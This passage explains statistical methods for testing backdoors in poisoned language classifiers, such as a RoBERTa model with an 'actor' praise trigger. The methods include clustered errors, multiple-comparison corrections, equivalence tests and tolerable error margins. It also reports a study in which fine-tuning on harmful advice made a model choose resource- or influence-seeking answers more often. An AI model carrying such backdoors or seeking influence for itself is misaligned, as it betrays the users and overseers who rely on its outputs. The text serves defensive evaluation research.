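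The same method works for comparing a poisoned model with its clean twin, since both can label the same reviews. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example for generative models, using a programming test with 164 problems. If two models solve about half of the problems, the difference between them must be 11 points to be significant when a researcher compares only their overall scores, but about 8 points when the researcher compares them problem by problem. Averaging many answers to each problem reduces the required difference to between 2 and 4 points, because a generative model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. An ordinary classifier gives the same label every time, so repeating the test on the same inputs adds no information.

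### What counts as one example

All these formulas assume independent examples. Suppose the tester had used only ten favourable adjectives and ten neutral ones, each in ten reviews. There would still be 100 reviews in each group, but if the classifier responds to "gifted" in one review, it will probably respond to it in the next. The design effect measures how much this similarity increases the variance:

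$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of reviews per adjective and $\rho$ is the correlation between results for the same adjective. With $m = 10$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the design effect is 5.5, so 100 reviews are worth about 18 independent ones. The interval around the 14-point gap would then run from about −18 to 46.

Real correlations can be even higher. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested a small language model on school maths problems made by putting different names and numbers into fixed templates. The score's standard deviation across draws of 100 problems was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. Sentence frames are templates too, so a tester who wants to know how a classifier responds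 to praise in general needs many frames, not just many adjectives in one.

Miller recommends analysing grouped data with clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation within groups. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, these were three times as large as ordinary standard errors. Kaplan tested six paraphrases of each question but resampled whole questions, so that the paraphrases would not count as independent evidence. These methods need a reasonable number of groups, however. When Qiu resampled whole templates with ten templates in the test, the intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time.

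The actor study's main test of unseen words used a single word, "robust". Testing it on 33 reviews shows how reliably that word works, but for a claim about unseen synonyms in general, the sample size is one. The test with five replacement words is better, but even if all five work, the true share of synonyms that work could be as low as 55%. That figure also assumes the words were chosen at random, whereas Yavuz and Gursoy chose theirs by distance from the trigger. Similarly, five paraphrases of each of 33 reviews aren't 165 independent examples.

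What counts as one example depends on the claim.

| Claim | One example is |
|---|---|
| This classifier responds to praise as well as to the frame | A new wording in its own review |
| This attack makes BERT models respond to praise | A separately trained model, with its own seed and choice of poisoned reviews |
| Semantic triggers generalise better than fixed-pattern triggers | A trigger, preferably tested in several trained models |

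Suppose a researcher trains five models with the same attack and measures gaps of 14, 2, 31, −6 and 19 points, each with a standard error of 7. The average is 12 points. With only five models, the 95% interval runs from about −6 to 30. Testing each model on unlimited reviews would narrow it only to about −4 to 28. Most of the variation comes from differences between the models, so a much narrower interval requires training more of them.

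Training runs don't always differ this much. When Kaplan fine-tuned language models twice on the same data with different seeds, the results agreed within their margins of error. The actor study reports no repeated runs, so chance may explain some of RoBERTa's erratic responses to "robust". Wang warns of the opposite mistake, retraining a model several times but testing every copy on the same questions. This measures the variation between training runs but not the variation between sets of questions.

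A mixed-effects model can account for reviews, wordings and trained models together by estimating the random variation from each separately. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes such models for several systems tested on the same items. According to the paper, a single estimate of the variation between groups is only an approximation if the items in some groups are much more repetitive than those in others.

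### Many triggers, many layers

A tester who tries 20 harmless phrases at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so with 20 tests a p-value must be below 0.0025 to count as significant. To keep 80% power to detect the gap between 62% and 48%, the tester would then need about 375 reviews per group instead of 197.

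Two other methods usually find more effects than Bonferroni. Holm's method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With $k$ tests, it compares the smallest with $0.05/k$, the next with $0.05/(k-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. It controls the risk of any false alarm as strictly as Bonferroni does, and it never finds fewer effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg method allows some false alarms but is designed to keep their expected share of the reported findings below 5%. It reports the results with the $i$ smallest p-values, where $i$ is the largest number for which the $i$-th smallest p-value is at most $0.05\,i/k$.

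For five triggers with p-values of 0.001, 0.011, 0.020, 0.035 and 0.30, one result is significant under Bonferroni, two under Holm and four under Benjamini–Hochberg. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a first search through many candidate triggers, when the tester will check those that pass on new reviews. Holm is better for a final claim about particular triggers. *evalci* (2026) describes free software that runs paired and clustered tests on language model results and corrects for multiple comparisons when testing many models.

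If a tester searches for a feature inside the network by training a probe at each of BERT's twelve layers and reports only the best accuracy, that result will also be partly luck. A Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary here because neighbouring layers contain similar information. The tester could instead shuffle the labels repeatedly, as for word scores, and set the threshold from the best accuracy of the twelve probes after each shuffle. A simpler option is to choose the layer using one set of reviews and measure the accuracy on another. The TCAV significance test also needs a correction when the tester applies it to many concepts, because it tests each one separately.

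### When a difference is not significant

A non-significant result means only that the data are compatible with no difference, and they may also be compatible with a large one. Bolaños and colleagues, for example, treated their dog classifier as having learned no shortcut because its score did not drop significantly without the ticking clock. They then gave their explanation method credit for not mentioning a clock.

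Given the reported margins of error, the true change in score in the dog experiment could be anywhere from a rise of about 10 points to a drop of nearly 9. For applause with laughter, a drop of 7.5 points was significant and counted as a shortcut. The dog experiment can't rule out a drop of that size, so "no shortcut" is a stronger conclusion than the data support.

To show that an effect is small, the tester can use an equivalence test. The tester chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter, and then checks whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin of zero. A 90% interval is appropriate because the method tests two claims at the 5% level each, that the difference is not too far above zero and that it is not too far below.

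Suppose a developer has repaired a poisoned classifier and wants to show that the frame "He is a … actor" no longer affects its output, within a margin of 5 points in either direction. The developer inserts neutral phrases containing the frame into one set of positive reviews and unrelated sentences of the same length into another.

| Labelled negative with the frame | Labelled negative with an unrelated sentence | 90% interval for the difference | Within 5 points? |
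|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 100 | 5 of 100 | −4.3 to 6.3 points | No |
| 24 of 400 | 20 of 400 | −1.7 to 3.7 points | Yes |

Both differences are 1 point and neither is significant, but only the larger experiment shows that the effect is within the margin. If the frame has no effect and about 5% of reviews come out negative in both groups, the developer needs about 330 reviews per group for an 80% chance of passing the test. If the rates are near 50%, the developer needs about 1,700 per group.

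The developer has to set the margin before seeing the results, because almost any result passes if the margin is wide enough. Kaplan used 5 points as a reference but acknowledges that he didn't set it before taking the measurements. He therefore reports each result's equivalence bound, the smallest margin it would have passed, and leaves readers to judge whether that is small enough.

Even a tight bound applies only to the conditions tested. Kaplan fine-tuned a language model on medical advice, three quarters of it harmful, and asked questions that gave it a chance to seek more resources or influence for itself. When the model reasoned before answering, it gave the acceptable answer 1.2 percentage points less often than a version trained on correct advice, with a 95% interval from 3.2 points less to 1.4 points more. When it answered without reasoning, the gap was 30 points. A classifier that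 passes an equivalence test on long, enthusiastic reviews may likewise fail on short or lukewarm ones.

### Choosing the smallest effect that matters

Published studies use different criteria for success. Adebayo and colleagues required a planted cue to work more than 85% of the time in a shortcut model and less than 10% in a normal one. Tsipras and colleagues counted the classes for which an attack worked more than half the time, and Bolaños and colleagues relied on statistical significance. In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) count an attack as successful if, as the training set grows, the poisoned model's expected error on both clean and triggered inputs stays within a constant multiple of the clean model's error on clean inputs. The constant can be any fixed number, so the definition gives no cut-off for a particular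 test.

These studies share no minimum effect size that a tester could simply adopt, and there is little reason to expect one number to suit every classifier. A better starting point is what the classifier is for. Suppose a film website receives 4,000 positive reviews a month that praise a male actor, and its owners could tolerate 200 more of them being wrongly labelled negative. The largest acceptable increase in the error rate is then

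$$\delta = \frac{200}{4{,}000} = 5 \text{ points}$$

The developer can use $\delta$ as the margin in an equivalence test, or put it into the sample-size formula to plan an experiment that would detect an increase that large. If only 400 such reviews arrived each month, the same tolerance would allow an increase of 50 points.

This calculation assumes that people write reviews without trying to exploit the backdoor. An attacker who can submit many inputs needs only one to succeed. A wording that never activates the backdoor in 100 trials could still activate it 3% of the time. At that rate, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success. For a spam filter or a safety classifier, the tolerable rate therefore depends on how many attempts an attacker can make and how much harm one success would do.

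A tester can also set the minimum effect size according to the decision that depends on the result. Suppose the developer plans to disable the backdoor by deleting the phrase "strong actor" from incoming reviews. The tester then needs to know how often other wordings still activate it, whether through praise or through the frame. In the example, 62% of unseen praise and 48% of neutral phrases activated it, so deleting "strong actor" would be a poor defence even if the 14-point gap were due to chance.
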